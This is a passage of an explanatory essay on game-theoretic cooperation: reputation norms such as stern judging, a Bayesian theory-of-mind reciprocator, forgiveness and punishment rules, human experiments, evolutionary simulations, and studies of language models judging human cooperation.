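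Ohtsuki and Iwasa checked all 256 possible norms of up to third order and found only eight that keep cooperation high and stable when players sometimes make mistakes. These "leading eight" include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning. A follow-up paper, *The leading eight* (Ohtsuki and Iwasa, 2006), explains what they have in common. People in good standing help each other, they can refuse to help a cheat without losing their standing, and someone who has lost good standing can regain it by helping a person who has it. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) works out exactly which norms are stable when players make various kinds of errors, and its conditions yield the same eight.

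These norms cover one donor and one recipient, but people often have to decide whether to help a group. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied groups of three in which each player can contribute to a pot that grows and is then shared equally. When the pot grew by only 10%, 128 combinations of a norm and a strategy kept cooperation stable. In all of them, players contribute if both of the others have good reputations, and a player with a good reputation holds back if exactly one of the others has a bad one. This stops cheats from benefiting, but the innocent third player also loses the contribution. In 12 of the 128, if too many players get a bad reputation, almost everyone ends up with one permanently.

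### What a graded belief adds

The Bayesian Reciprocator uses probabilities instead of good and bad labels, and it can revise them after watching Alice deal with somebody else.

Suppose Carol is a reciprocator, with the same numbers as in the Give-Keep game. She and Alice have both seen Dave refuse someone for no reason, so each puts the chance that he is a reciprocator at 0.09. Carol then sees Alice refuse Dave. A reciprocator or a selfish person would have refused him, but an altruist would have helped, so Carol's belief that Alice is a reciprocator rises from 0.50 to 0.66. If Alice had refused a stranger, that belief would have fallen to 0.09. If Alice had helped Dave, Carol would have concluded that she was probably an altruist (0.86) and would not have helped Alice.

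Stern judging gives the same verdicts, but nobody had to give Carol that norm. She asked what each type of person would have done, given what Alice believed about Dave. She could do the same in a game for which nobody has written a norm. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also found that their agent tells altruists from reciprocators faster by watching them interact with others than by interacting with them itself, because altruists keep helping people whom everyone knows to be selfish.

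Probabilities also reflect how strong the evidence is. Under the leading eight, one act can turn a good reputation bad, however long the person's record. Carol can instead give ten kind acts more weight than one refusal. She can also treat the same person differently depending on what a gift costs and is worth. If she thinks there is a 0.2 chance that Alice is a reciprocator, she will refuse her a gift that costs 1 and is worth 3, but will give her one that costs 1 and is worth 10.

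People may find it too much work to track everyone's reputation without rounding it into categories. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, a 2021 study, describes this as an excessive mental burden, but a computer has much less reason to round.

### When observers disagree

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. Suppose instead that Bob helps someone, but Carol mistakenly thinks he refused. She now thinks he is bad, while everyone else thinks he is good. When Bob next needs help, Carol refuses, believing this is justified. Alice sees her refuse a man in good standing and decides she is bad. Alice later refuses to help Carol, and someone who still thinks well of Carol decides Alice is bad. One misperception has damaged three reputations, even though everyone followed the same norm.

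In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) simulated this in populations of 50, where helping gave a benefit five times its cost. Each bystander saw 90% of interactions and misperceived 5% of those. In each simulation, players using one of the leading eight strategies competed with players who always helped and players who never did, and players tended to copy those who earned more.

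Most of the eight failed:

- Simple standing, stern judging and two others almost disappeared. Players used each of them less than 1% of the time.
- A fifth norm lasted half the time, but its followers came to think everyone was bad and helped nobody.
- Two more lasted 30% and 24% of the time, and players who never helped were dominant for most of the rest.
- Only "consistent standing" prevailed, at 89%. It resembles stern judging, except that it expects two people with bad names to help each other. Even when it was common, players rarely cooperated more than 65% of the time.

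The first four norms failed partly because they let a bad person earn a good reputation by refusing to help another bad person. Two cheats could restore their reputations by refusing each other. In mixed populations, followers of these norms thought well of 31% to 50% of the players who never helped. Stern judging did especially badly because its followers ended up assigning reputations more or less at random.

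Grading reputations more finely than good or bad may help. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, found that this can keep cooperation stable when information is imperfect. But grades alone don't solve the problem, since the Bayesian Reciprocator also lost out to selfish players once observers misperceived 7.5% of acts.

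### Judging an act from the actor's point of view

Alice marked Carol down because Alice judged Carol's refusal by her own opinion of Bob. She could have asked what Carol thought of him. Carol believed Bob was a cheat, so from her point of view she was right to refuse. To see this, Alice has to allow for Carol's false belief.

Radzvilavicius, Stewart and Plotkin (2019), in *Evolution of empathetic moral evaluation*, measured how much this helps. They gave observers a probability *E* of judging a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient instead of their own. Everyone judges from their own point of view at *E* = 0 and from the donor's at *E* = 1. They simulated 50 populations of 100 players for 150,000 generations each.

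As *E* rose, average cooperation went from almost none to almost complete. When observers usually took the donor's point of view, stern judging produced the most cooperation, followed by simple standing and then image scoring. When they never did, image scoring produced the most. Image scoring ignores the recipient's reputation, so it doesn't matter whose opinion of the recipient an observer uses.

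This is some of the best evidence that theory of mind helps a society cooperate, but there are three reasons for caution. First, the simulated observers were told the donor's opinion, whereas a real observer would have to infer it and would sometimes get it wrong. A selfish donor could also pretend to think badly of everyone, and Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that a fully understanding society might encourage this.

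Second, a public record of reputations can substitute for taking the donor's point of view. In the paper's equations, always taking that point of view gives the same result as having everyone agree about reputations. A community that keeps one trusted record therefore doesn't need its members to work out what the others think.

Third, taking another's point of view doesn't always benefit the person who does it. When Radzvilavicius and colleagues let *E* evolve under stern judging, it rose only if it started high enough. Below that level, players who took others' point of view less often earned more, so *E* fell to zero and cooperation collapsed. A machine that judged people this generously might therefore do worse than others if few of them did the same.

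### Language models as judges

People already ask language models for advice about other people, so it matters which norms these models apply. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another. Each included the second person's reputation, and the model had to label the first person good or bad.

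All but one of the models generally rated helping a good person as good and refusing one as bad. Most also rated helping a bad person as good, but they differed on whether refusing one was acceptable, which puts these models somewhere between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who judged each other by a single norm, with a benefit five times the cost and errors 1% of the time. When everyone shared the same reputations, players cooperated 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. When reputations were private, the order changed, as it had for Radzvilavicius and colleagues. Llama's norm went from producing the most cooperation to almost none, while the norm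 of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount. The best norm to train into a model therefore depends on whether the people who use the model share a record of reputations.

The word "influence" in the paper's title refers to this simulation, in which everyone adopts the model's verdict. Pires and colleagues didn't test whether real people adopt it. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the trend towards simple standing may not have continued in newer models.

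Extra instructions also shifted the models' norms. When told to maximize cooperation, all the models tested moved towards image scoring, which is a good choice if reputations are private and a poor one if they are public. When asked to imagine what they would have done in the donor's place, two moved towards shunning, one towards simple standing and one towards image scoring. But imagining oneself in the donor's place is different from working out what the donor believed. The descriptions gave only the model's own opinion of the recipient, never the donor's, so the study doesn't show whether a model can recognise a refusal that rests on a mistake.

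Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the situation affected their judgments even more. Other people may disagree with one person's bias and correct it, but if everyone consults the same model, they may all accept the same unfair verdict.

Judging groups seems to be harder for language models. Wei and colleagues found that models were more inclined to punish when they had more information about everyone's reputations, but they did not fully follow the rule that keeps groups cooperating.

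### What an AI would need in practice

A reputation is useful only if it stays with the person who earned it. Nowak and Sigmund found that, wherever indirect reciprocity works, players do best by giving strangers the benefit of the doubt. The Bayesian Reciprocator does this too, but it lets a cheat benefit from taking a new name. Under Dave's old name, Carol thinks there is a 0.09 chance that he is a reciprocator, and she doesn't help him. If he comes back under a new name, the chance returns to 0.50 and she helps him. Carol could prevent this by distrusting all newcomers, but that would mostly harm honest ones. It would be better if people could not change identities so easily.

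The AI also needs records it can trust. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (2021) points out that people who deal with strangers, such as online shoppers, have to rely on scores from institutions or third parties. A shared score prevents the disagreements that made most of the leading eight fail, but it can still be unfair. If the record shows only that Alice refused twice, nobody can tell whether she refused cheats or kind people. It should also show whom she refused and what she could have known about them at the time.

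False reports are especially dangerous because people take gossip seriously. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes experiments in which participants acted on third-party reports even when the reports were unreliable. Hilbe and colleagues cite evidence that gossip can greatly change people's beliefs even about events they all witnessed.

Theory of mind can help here, because how much a report should count depends on the aims of the person making it. Suppose Dave tells Carol that Alice cheated him. If Dave is honest, he might say this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, so Carol should multiply her odds that Alice cheated by nine. If he has a grudge and would say it 90% of the time either way, she should ignore it.

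*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in experiments with language-model agents, cooperation survived untruthful gossip because agents could check it against their own experience. Carol has never met Alice, so she can't check Dave's story about Alice this way. But she can compare his earlier stories with events she saw herself, and believe him about Alice only as far as those stories were true.

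## What is a proportionate response?

Even when Bob has some idea of what Alice is like, he still has to decide how to treat her. One slip can start a feud if he answers every refusal with a refusal of his own, but if he overlooks them all, she can take from him for as long as she likes.

### Fixed rules and a single mistake

The simplest rules for repeated games look only at the last round. Four numbers define each rule, namely the probabilities that a player gives after each of the four things that can have happened. Game theorists write the four cases as CC, CD, DC and DD, with C for cooperating, D for defecting and the player's own move first. These are four of the rules that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues included in their simulations:

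| Rule | Both gave (CC) | I gave, you kept (CD) | I kept, you gave (DC) | Both kept (DD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Players using any of these rules start by giving. Suppose Alice and Bob both use tit-for-tat in the gift game, where a gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. They choose at the same time, and in the second round Bob keeps by accident.

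| Round | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gives | gives |
| 2 | gives | keeps by accident |
| 3 | keeps | gives |
| 4 | gives | keeps |
| 5 | keeps | gives |

From then on they take turns retaliating, and each earns an average of 1 a round instead of 2. Only another mistake can break the pattern. If the player who was about to keep gives by accident, both go back to giving. If the player who was about to give keeps by accident, both start keeping. However rare mistakes are, two tit-for-tat players will give only half the time if they play long enough.

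A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats a move that earned 2 or 3 and changes one that earned 0 or −1. After Bob's slip, Alice switches to keeping because her gift earned her −1, and Bob goes on keeping because it earned him 3. Both then get 0, so both switch, and in the fourth round they are giving again. The drawback is that a win-stay-lose-shift player will give every second round to someone who always keeps.

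Under generous tit-for-tat, Alice overlooks Bob's slip with probability 0.66. If she retaliates instead, Bob has the same chance of overlooking that, and so on, so the chance that the feud continues after three such opportunities is about 4%. But a generous player also gives to a persistent defector about two rounds in three. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues chose 0.66 as the best value for these payoffs. A higher value would make defecting more profitable than cooperating, because a persistent defector already collects 0.66 × 3 = 1.98 a round from a generous player, just under the 2 that cooperating players earn.

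Forgiver works only if the players take turns. Suppose Bob keeps by accident and Alice keeps in reply. Bob sees that both kept, so he gives, and Alice gives in reply. If they choose simultaneously, two Forgiver players alternate just as tit-for-tat players do, until another mistake restores cooperation. Win-stay-lose-shift has the opposite weakness, because players who take turns never return to steady cooperation after a mistake. Against someone who always keeps, a Forgiver player gives half the time.

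All these rules fix in advance how much a player forgives, so the player treats a refusal from a longtime partner the same as one from a known cheat.

### How much trust a gift requires

The Bayesian Reciprocator has no fixed rate of forgiveness. Suppose a gift costs Bob *c* and is worth *b* to Alice, and let *B* be the probability he assigns to her being a reciprocator like him. His utility function values the gift at −*c* + *B* × *b* and keeping at 0, so he gives if

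*B* > *c*/*b*

A gift that costs Bob 1 and is worth 3 to Alice requires a belief of more than 0.33. Bob would accept a cost of up to 1.50 to give Alice 3 if his belief were 0.50, and up to 2.85 if it were 0.95. Stronger trust justifies costlier help, but the cost never exceeds what the gift is worth to her. A stranger starts at 0.50, and so can expect only gifts worth more than twice what they cost Bob.

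Bob's response is all or nothing when there is only one possible gift, but it becomes graded when he can choose between gifts. Suppose he can pay 1 to give Alice 3, or pay 3 to give her 6. The large gift costs him 2 more than the small one and gives her 3 more, so he prefers it only if his belief is above 0.67. Between 0.33 and 0.67 he makes the small gift, and below 0.33 he gives nothing.

A player can respond proportionately without any theory of mind. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies players who estimate how often their partner gives after a gift and after a refusal, then adopt the most likely estimate as their own strategy. If Alice lets three refusals in ten pass, Bob ends up letting about three in ten of hers pass, without needing any idea of what she wants or believes. In simulations where players'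 choices could enrich or deplete a shared resource, this strategy dominated and raised cooperation, but only when tit-for-tat was not among its competitors. It also has trouble when two such players meet, because each is trying to learn a fixed strategy that the other doesn't have.

### Forgiving a partner and a newcomer

Bob's forgiveness comes from the same belief update that he uses to work out what Alice is like. Suppose again that players do the opposite of what they meant 5% of the time, and that Alice refuses Bob although he has given her no reason to. If she is a newcomer, his belief that she is a reciprocator falls from 0.50 to 0.09, as in the Give-Keep game.

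Now suppose she is an established partner. Based on her record, Bob puts the chance that she is a reciprocator at 0.95, that she is selfish at 0.04 and that she is an altruist at 0.01. The chance that each type refuses is the same as for a newcomer.

| Alice's type | Belief before | Chance of refusing | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.55 |
| Selfish | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.0380 | 0.44 |
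| Altruist | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |

With *c*/*b* at one third, a belief of 0.55 is high enough for Bob to forgive his partner and give again, but at 0.09 he refuses the newcomer, although both did the same thing. If his partner refuses a second time in a row, Bob's belief drops to 0.06 and he stops giving to her too. A partner who has turned selfish therefore gets one more gift from him, whereas under win-stay-lose-shift he would give every second round forever.

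A clever partner can exploit this patience. If Alice gives after her refusal, Bob's belief immediately returns to 0.95, and she can refuse again. If she refuses every second time, his belief alternates between 0.95 and 0.55, and he gives every time. Bob's list of types doesn't include a partner who behaves this way, just as it doesn't include the patient swindler.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the agent's strictness with newcomers to the weight that people put on first impressions. If Bob's starting beliefs are accurate, 86% of the newcomers who refuse him are selfish, compared with 44% of the established partners who do, and it would be odd to ignore that difference. But the strictness can be unfair to a well-meaning newcomer, who makes mistakes exactly as often as a well-meaning friend but, unlike the friend, loses a gift for it. Giving next time brings Bob's belief back to 0.50,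 but this doesn't help a newcomer who deals with him only once.

Bob would also be more patient if he planned ahead instead of counting only what the current gift costs him and is worth to Alice. Suppose overlooking her slip could save a partnership worth 2 a round to him for the next 20 rounds. Even a 9% chance of saving it is worth 3.6, well above the 1 that a gift costs.

I think the starting belief is more worrying than the update. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that an agent could base it on visible features that tend to go with cooperation, and they point out that a cheat who looked trustworthy would soon be found out. They don't discuss the honest person who looks untrustworthy. If something about Alice's appearance lowered Bob's starting belief to 0.30, he would refuse her before she had done anything. One gift from her would raise it to about 0.45, but she would have to give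 first, perhaps to someone who had just turned her down. A machine that set its starting beliefs this way would be prejudiced, even if every later step in its reasoning was sound.

### Kindness and intention in economics

Economists had already built models in which people's generosity depends on what they think of each other. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, started from the observation that people will give something up to help those who are kind to them and to hurt those who are unkind, but less readily as the price rises. He measured Bob's kindness to Alice by comparing what Bob gives her with what he could have given her:

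kindness = (what she gets − her equitable payoff) / (the most she could get − the least she could get)

Her equitable payoff lies halfway between the most and the least that Bob could leave her with, not counting options that waste something for nobody's benefit. In the gift game, if Alice gives, Bob can leave her with 2 by giving or −1 by keeping. The equitable payoff is 0.5, so giving has a kindness of 0.5 and keeping has a kindness of −0.5. Bob's utility is then

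his payoff + her kindness to him × (1 + his kindness to her)

If Alice gives, Bob gets 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.75 by giving and 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.25 by keeping, so he keeps. But if we divide all the payoffs by ten, he gets 0.95 by giving and 0.55 by keeping, so he gives. Rabin doesn't say what units to use, so only the direction of the change is meaningful. The Bayesian Reciprocator's threshold, by contrast, depends on the ratio of cost to benefit, so with the same belief it would make the same choice over pennies as over millions.

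Kindness in Rabin's theory depends on intentions, which depend on what people expect. Suppose Alice and Bob would like to spend the evening together, but she prefers boxing and he prefers opera. She goes to the boxing. If Bob thinks she expected to find him there, he won't see her choice as unkind. If he thinks she expected him to be at the opera, he will think she spoiled her own evening in order to spoil his. To tell the difference, he has to consider what she believed about him, which takes recursive theory of mind.

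People in this theory also don't feel grateful for help that the other person was forced to give. Rabin's example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player can only cooperate. The other then defects, since there is no kindness to repay. The Bayesian Reciprocator would also learn nothing from forced help, because every type of player would have given it. But it might still give in return, since it bases its decision on what it thinks of the person, not on whether the last act was kind.

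In this respect the Bayesian Reciprocator is closer to the model in Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998), where people put a weight on each other's income that depends on how altruistic they believe the other to be. Unlike the Bayesian Reciprocator, some people in Levine's model are spiteful. In Falk and Fischbacher's *A Theory of Reciprocity* (2006), the kindness of an act depends on both its consequences and the intention behind it.

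The Bayesian Reciprocator adds to these theories a way to learn about others from a series of acts. Rabin's theory describes equilibria, in which everybody's beliefs about everybody else are already correct. In his prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is always an equilibrium, and mutual cooperation is also one if the stakes are small. The theory doesn't explain how two people who have just met would reach one rather than the other.

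### What people do when mistakes happen

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with mistakes. In the main groups, the computer reversed one choice in eight. It told players when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's. Rand and colleagues later reused the set-up and some of the data for their study of visible intentions.

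The researchers measured two kinds of patience. Players were lenient if they kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. They were forgiving if they stopped cooperating in response to a defection and then started again. The table shows how often players showed each kind in the last four games of a session.

| Benefit relative to cost | Cooperated in the first round | Cooperated overall | Were lenient | Were forgiving |
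|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were much more patient when cooperation was worth more, as expected from the *c*/*b* threshold. Fudenberg and colleagues instead explain the low figures in the top row by the fact that, at a ratio of 1.5, no pattern of cooperation is stable among players who care only about their own earnings, and those who always defected did best.

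Mistakes also made people more lenient, though less so when they were more frequent. With a ratio of 4, players overlooked 42% of first defections when there were no mistakes, 77% when the computer reversed one choice in sixteen, and 66% when it reversed one in eight. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. By that reasoning, they should have been most lenient when errors were most common. Fudenberg and colleagues found the drop from 77% to 66% surprising and did not explain it.

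They also estimated which strategies people were using. With a ratio of 4 and one choice in eight reversed, about 63% used lenient strategies, most commonly tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after the partner has defected twice in a row. About 7% used plain tit-for-tat, 23% always defected, and nobody seemed to use win-stay-lose-shift. The researchers then calculated what each strategy would have earned against this mix of players. Tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points on average, only about 2% more than the 29.0 for tit-for-tat, which retaliates and forgives immediately. Win-stay-lose-shift would have earned 25.4 and constant defection 21.0.

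Tit-for-two-tats has the same weakness as the Bayesian Reciprocator, since a partner can defect every second round without retaliation. Hardly anyone in the experiment tried this.

The results seem to hold up. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

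The results' implications for theory of mind are less clear. Tit-for-two-tats is a fixed rule with a slightly longer memory than tit-for-tat, and a machine could follow it without representing anyone's intentions. But counting defections may be people's rough way of working out intentions, as Rand and colleagues suggested. Such a rule works well when the game and the error rate stay the same, but it can't make a player more patient with an old partner than with a new one, or more patient when more is at stake.

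People may also be lenient for a different reason than the Bayesian Reciprocator, which is lenient because it values its partner's payoff. At the end of each session, participants could share money with a stranger who could do nothing in return. Those who shared more were no more lenient in the games. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that people were lenient mainly because it earned them more money.

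### Withholding help and punishing

The Bayesian Reciprocator's harshest response is to stop helping. The weight it gives to another player's payoff is a probability, which can't be negative, so it never gives up any of its own payoff to make that player worse off.

People sometimes give up money to deprive someone who has treated them badly. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Rabin cites experiments in which people turned down unfair offers even though they would never play again. He expects this to become rarer as the stakes rise. He thinks most people would reject 10 cents out of a dollar, but the vast majority would accept $1 million out of $10 million.

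Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave costly punishment to future work, but suggest that their model could include it by reversing the sign of the other player's payoff. This small change to the formula would have large effects. Suppose Bob weighted Alice's payoff by the probability that she is a reciprocator minus the probability that she is selfish. If Alice were a newcomer who had refused once, that weight would be 0.09 − 0.86 = −0.77. Giving up 1 of his own payoff to reduce hers by 3 would then be worth −1 + 0.77 × 3 = 1.31 to Bob, so he would punish her.

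Suppose her refusal was an accident. If Bob only withholds his help, she misses a gift and can win back his trust by giving next time. If he punishes her, she loses 3 for her mistake and has good reason to think he is hostile. She may then punish him in return, which restarts the feud that began with tit-for-tat, except that every round now leaves them both worse off than if they had never met. A machine advising a government in a crisis would need to be much more certain of the other side's intent to recommend punishment than to recommend stopping help.

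## Does theory of mind beat fixed rules in simulated populations?

Players who follow a fixed rule are predictable, so a partner who knows the rule can exploit them. Sometimes the exploiter also needs only a fixed rule. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's 2012 proof that, in an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who looks only at the last round can force a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extortioner uses this to ensure a larger gain than the partner's.

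Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues included one such rule, Extort2, in their simulations. A player using it keeps in the first round. After that, the player gives with probability 0.85 if both gave in the last round, 0.5 if only the extortioner gave, 0.35 if only the partner gave, and 0 if both kept. Suppose Alice uses Extort2 in the gift game, with the same payoffs as before. In a long game, she and Bob would earn these averages per round:

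| How often Bob gives | Bob earns | Alice earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Always | 1.10 | 2.30 |

Bob does best by always giving, although Alice then earns about twice as much as he does. If he just tries things out and sticks with what works, he will end up always giving.

Press and Dyson suggested that a player with a theory of mind could resist extortion. Bob might realise that Alice wants his gifts and refuse to give until she offers better terms. But this works only if she can change her rule. If she is a program that always runs Extort2, he loses 1.10 a round and gains nothing by refusing. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested such strategies on people and suggests that extortion can work better when people know about their opponent and play for longer. Some participants never became more cooperative,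 either because they didn't notice that giving benefited them or because they deliberately refused.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues present the Bayesian Reciprocator as the player Press and Dyson imagined. Once it recognises an extortioner, it gives no weight to the extortioner's payoff and keeps. But a player who always keeps is just as hard to extort. It is harder to resist exploiters while still cooperating with everybody else, and the payoff from doing so depends on who else is in the population.

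### How a strategy spreads

Evolutionary simulations let types of player compete over many generations. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used a standard method called the Moran process, which works like this:

1. Players play against each other and add up their payoffs.
2. The computer picks one player at random.
3. That player usually copies the type of another player, and is more likely to copy one with a high total payoff. Occasionally, the player switches to a random type instead.
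4. The process starts again with the new population.

The main simulations had ten players and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a random switch. A type whose total payoff was one point higher than another's was about seven times as likely to be copied. By luck, a type could still spread for a while even if it earned less than its rivals. The researchers then calculated each type's long-run share of the population.

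Copying successful players does not require theory of mind. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that people who copy whoever is successful probably have a limited understanding of the game, because otherwise they would compare what each option would earn them. So even the Bayesian Reciprocator uses its theory of mind only within games, and whether others copy it depends only on its success.

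Reciprocators can earn more than selfish players with fewer reciprocators in the population when games last longer. Suppose ten players all play the gift game with one another and nobody makes mistakes. Two reciprocators earn 2 each in every round. A reciprocator who meets a selfish player gives in the first round, losing 1 while the selfish player gains 3, and then stops giving. In one-round games, reciprocators always earn less than selfish players. In three-round games, they earn more only when at least five of the ten players are reciprocators. In nine-round games, two are enough.

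### Games that are never the same twice

People rarely face the same choice twice, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built the Game Generator, a program that makes up a new game for every interaction. It picks one player to decide and one or two others who might benefit. It then draws some possible gifts, each with its own loss to the giver and gain to the recipient, and adds the option of doing nothing. In one game, Alice might choose between giving up 1 so that Bob gains 3 and doing nothing. In the next, Bob might be able to give up 2 so that Carol gains 7.

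Every gift raises the recipient's payoff by more than it lowers the giver's. In the simulations, the average gift lowered the giver's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 6, and more than a third of the gifts didn't lower the giver's payoff at all, which favored cooperation. Tit-for-tat can't play because the options have no labels, so it can't tell which one counts as cooperating. The Bayesian Reciprocator therefore competed mainly against selfish players and altruists.

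The researchers tested direct reciprocity by having pairs play repeatedly in private. To test indirect reciprocity, they had each pair meet only once but let other players watch. The table shows where the Bayesian Reciprocator did best.

| Setting | What varied | Where the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated private games, 2.5% action errors | Number of rounds | Three or more |
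| Repeated private games, nine rounds | Action errors | Below 30% |
| One-off games | Share of interactions that everyone saw | Once the share was high enough |
| One-off games, watched by others | Action errors | Up to more than 20%, if enough interactions were public |
| One-off games, all public | Observation errors | Below 7.5% |

Selfish players won outside these ranges. Within them, the population also earned more, so the agent was spreading by cooperating rather than by exploiting others. The agent identified selfish players after a few games, but it took longer when there were more action errors, so it then needed longer games to succeed.

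The agent tolerates few observation errors. This is a serious weakness for a machine that has to judge people from incomplete footage or second-hand reports, where an error rate of 7.5% would not be surprising.

The researchers also combined repeated games with public ones. The more rounds each pair played, the fewer interactions needed to be public, and the trade-off was roughly linear. They did not have to change the agent for any of these settings, which supports their claim that it is a general cooperator.

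### The prisoner's dilemma

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues returned to the repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare the agent with fixed rules: tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, Forgiver, Extort2, always giving, and always keeping. The population now had 100 players, and new types appeared so rarely that each either took over or died out before the next arrived.

The first simulations did not include the Bayesian Reciprocator. When errors were rare, games long and gifts valuable, the most common type was win-stay-lose-shift if players chose simultaneously and Forgiver if they took turns. Otherwise, players who never gave took over. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down completely once the error rate exceeded about 10%.

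Once the Bayesian Reciprocator was added to the population, it became the most common type under nearly all the conditions tested. It still beat every rival at error rates of 20% to 30%, and it made cooperation possible in shorter games and with less valuable gifts. The same version of the agent won whether players moved simultaneously or in turn, whereas the best fixed rule depended on the order of moves. It also won against all the rules that depend only on the previous round and never act at random.

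### Is theory of mind the reason?

These results show that the Bayesian Reciprocator beats its rivals, but it differs from the fixed rules in several ways besides having a theory of mind.

Some of the Bayesian Reciprocator's tolerance of errors may come from its longer memory. It uses everything it has seen, while the fixed rules look back only one round. Suppose Alice means to give every time, but a quarter of her acts go wrong. Someone who judges her by a single act will be misled 25% of the time. Someone who simply counts nine acts and goes by the majority will be misled only about 5% of the time.

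Some fixed strategies are stronger than tit-for-tat. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) used computer optimisation to train strategies against more than 170 opponents. The trained strategies won standard tournaments against the whole field and were among the best when moves could go wrong. Winning a tournament against a fixed field does not show that a strategy could sustain cooperation in an evolving population. But strategies like these are a better starting point than tit-for-tat for anyone looking for a simpler rule that matches the Bayesian Reciprocator.

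The agent also has better information than its rivals, because its list of types covers everyone in the simulation. A real newcomer to a population would not have this advantage.

The most important difference is what the agent values. A selfish player in these simulations would gain nothing from a theory of mind, because each player considers only the current game, and keeping earns the most no matter what the other player thinks. So the agent can't win without its concern for others' payoffs. It is harder to say whether it also needs a theory of mind, because that would take a comparison with an agent that has the same concern but estimates others' character more crudely. For example, Bob could weight Alice's payoff by the share of past games in which she gave, without considering why she gave or refused.

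Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues do not describe such a comparison. Their supplementary tests change the agent's starting beliefs, mix the two kinds of reciprocity and add more rivals. The closest is a test in the Game Generator against players who dislike inequality and try to keep their total payoffs level with their partners'. These players can respond to what others have done, even in games where tit-for-tat can't, but they don't infer what anyone is like. The Bayesian Reciprocator beat them, which is some evidence that it benefits from inferring what others are like as well as tracking payoffs. But these players also have different values from the Bayesian Reciprocator, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of theory of mind either.

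Bob's accidental refusal in the Give-Keep game gives a reason to expect theory of mind to help, because it shows how theory of mind can save one partnership. But the example doesn't show how much of the agent's advantage across a whole population comes from theory of mind.

The selfish rivals were also easy to beat because they neither planned ahead nor tried to manipulate what others believed. In a nine-round gift game, two reciprocators earn 18 each. A player who gives for eight rounds and keeps in the ninth would earn 19 against a reciprocator, who would have no chance to respond. Such players could spread in a population of reciprocators. Once they were common, cooperation could break down from the last round backwards, as in the earlier ten-round example. This would be less likely if nobody knew when the game would end. The published simulations included no such player, so they do not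 show how well the Bayesian Reciprocator would do against one.

### Theory of mind without concern for others

In *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind* (2020), Qi and Vul come closer to separating what players value from how they predict each other's choices. They simulated two versions each of selfish, altruistic and spiteful players. One version assumed that the other player chose at random. The second had a theory of mind, meaning that it estimated from the other player's past choices how much that player cared about its partner's payoff, and used this to predict the next choice. A seventh type of player used tit-for-tat.

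Each pair played 100 rounds, with new payoffs every time. Qi and Vul then simulated evolution from equal numbers of all seven types.

| Games | Result |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemmas with changing payoffs | Tit-for-tat dominated |
| Games in which both players face the same choices and payoffs | About 70% selfish without theory of mind, 30% selfish with it |
| All games with two players and two options each | Selfish players with theory of mind dominated |

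Varying the payoffs was not enough to make theory of mind useful. In the first set of games, tit-for-tat won even though the payoffs changed every round, and selfish players did equally well with or without theory of mind. Selfish players always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, so predicting the other player's choice doesn't help them.

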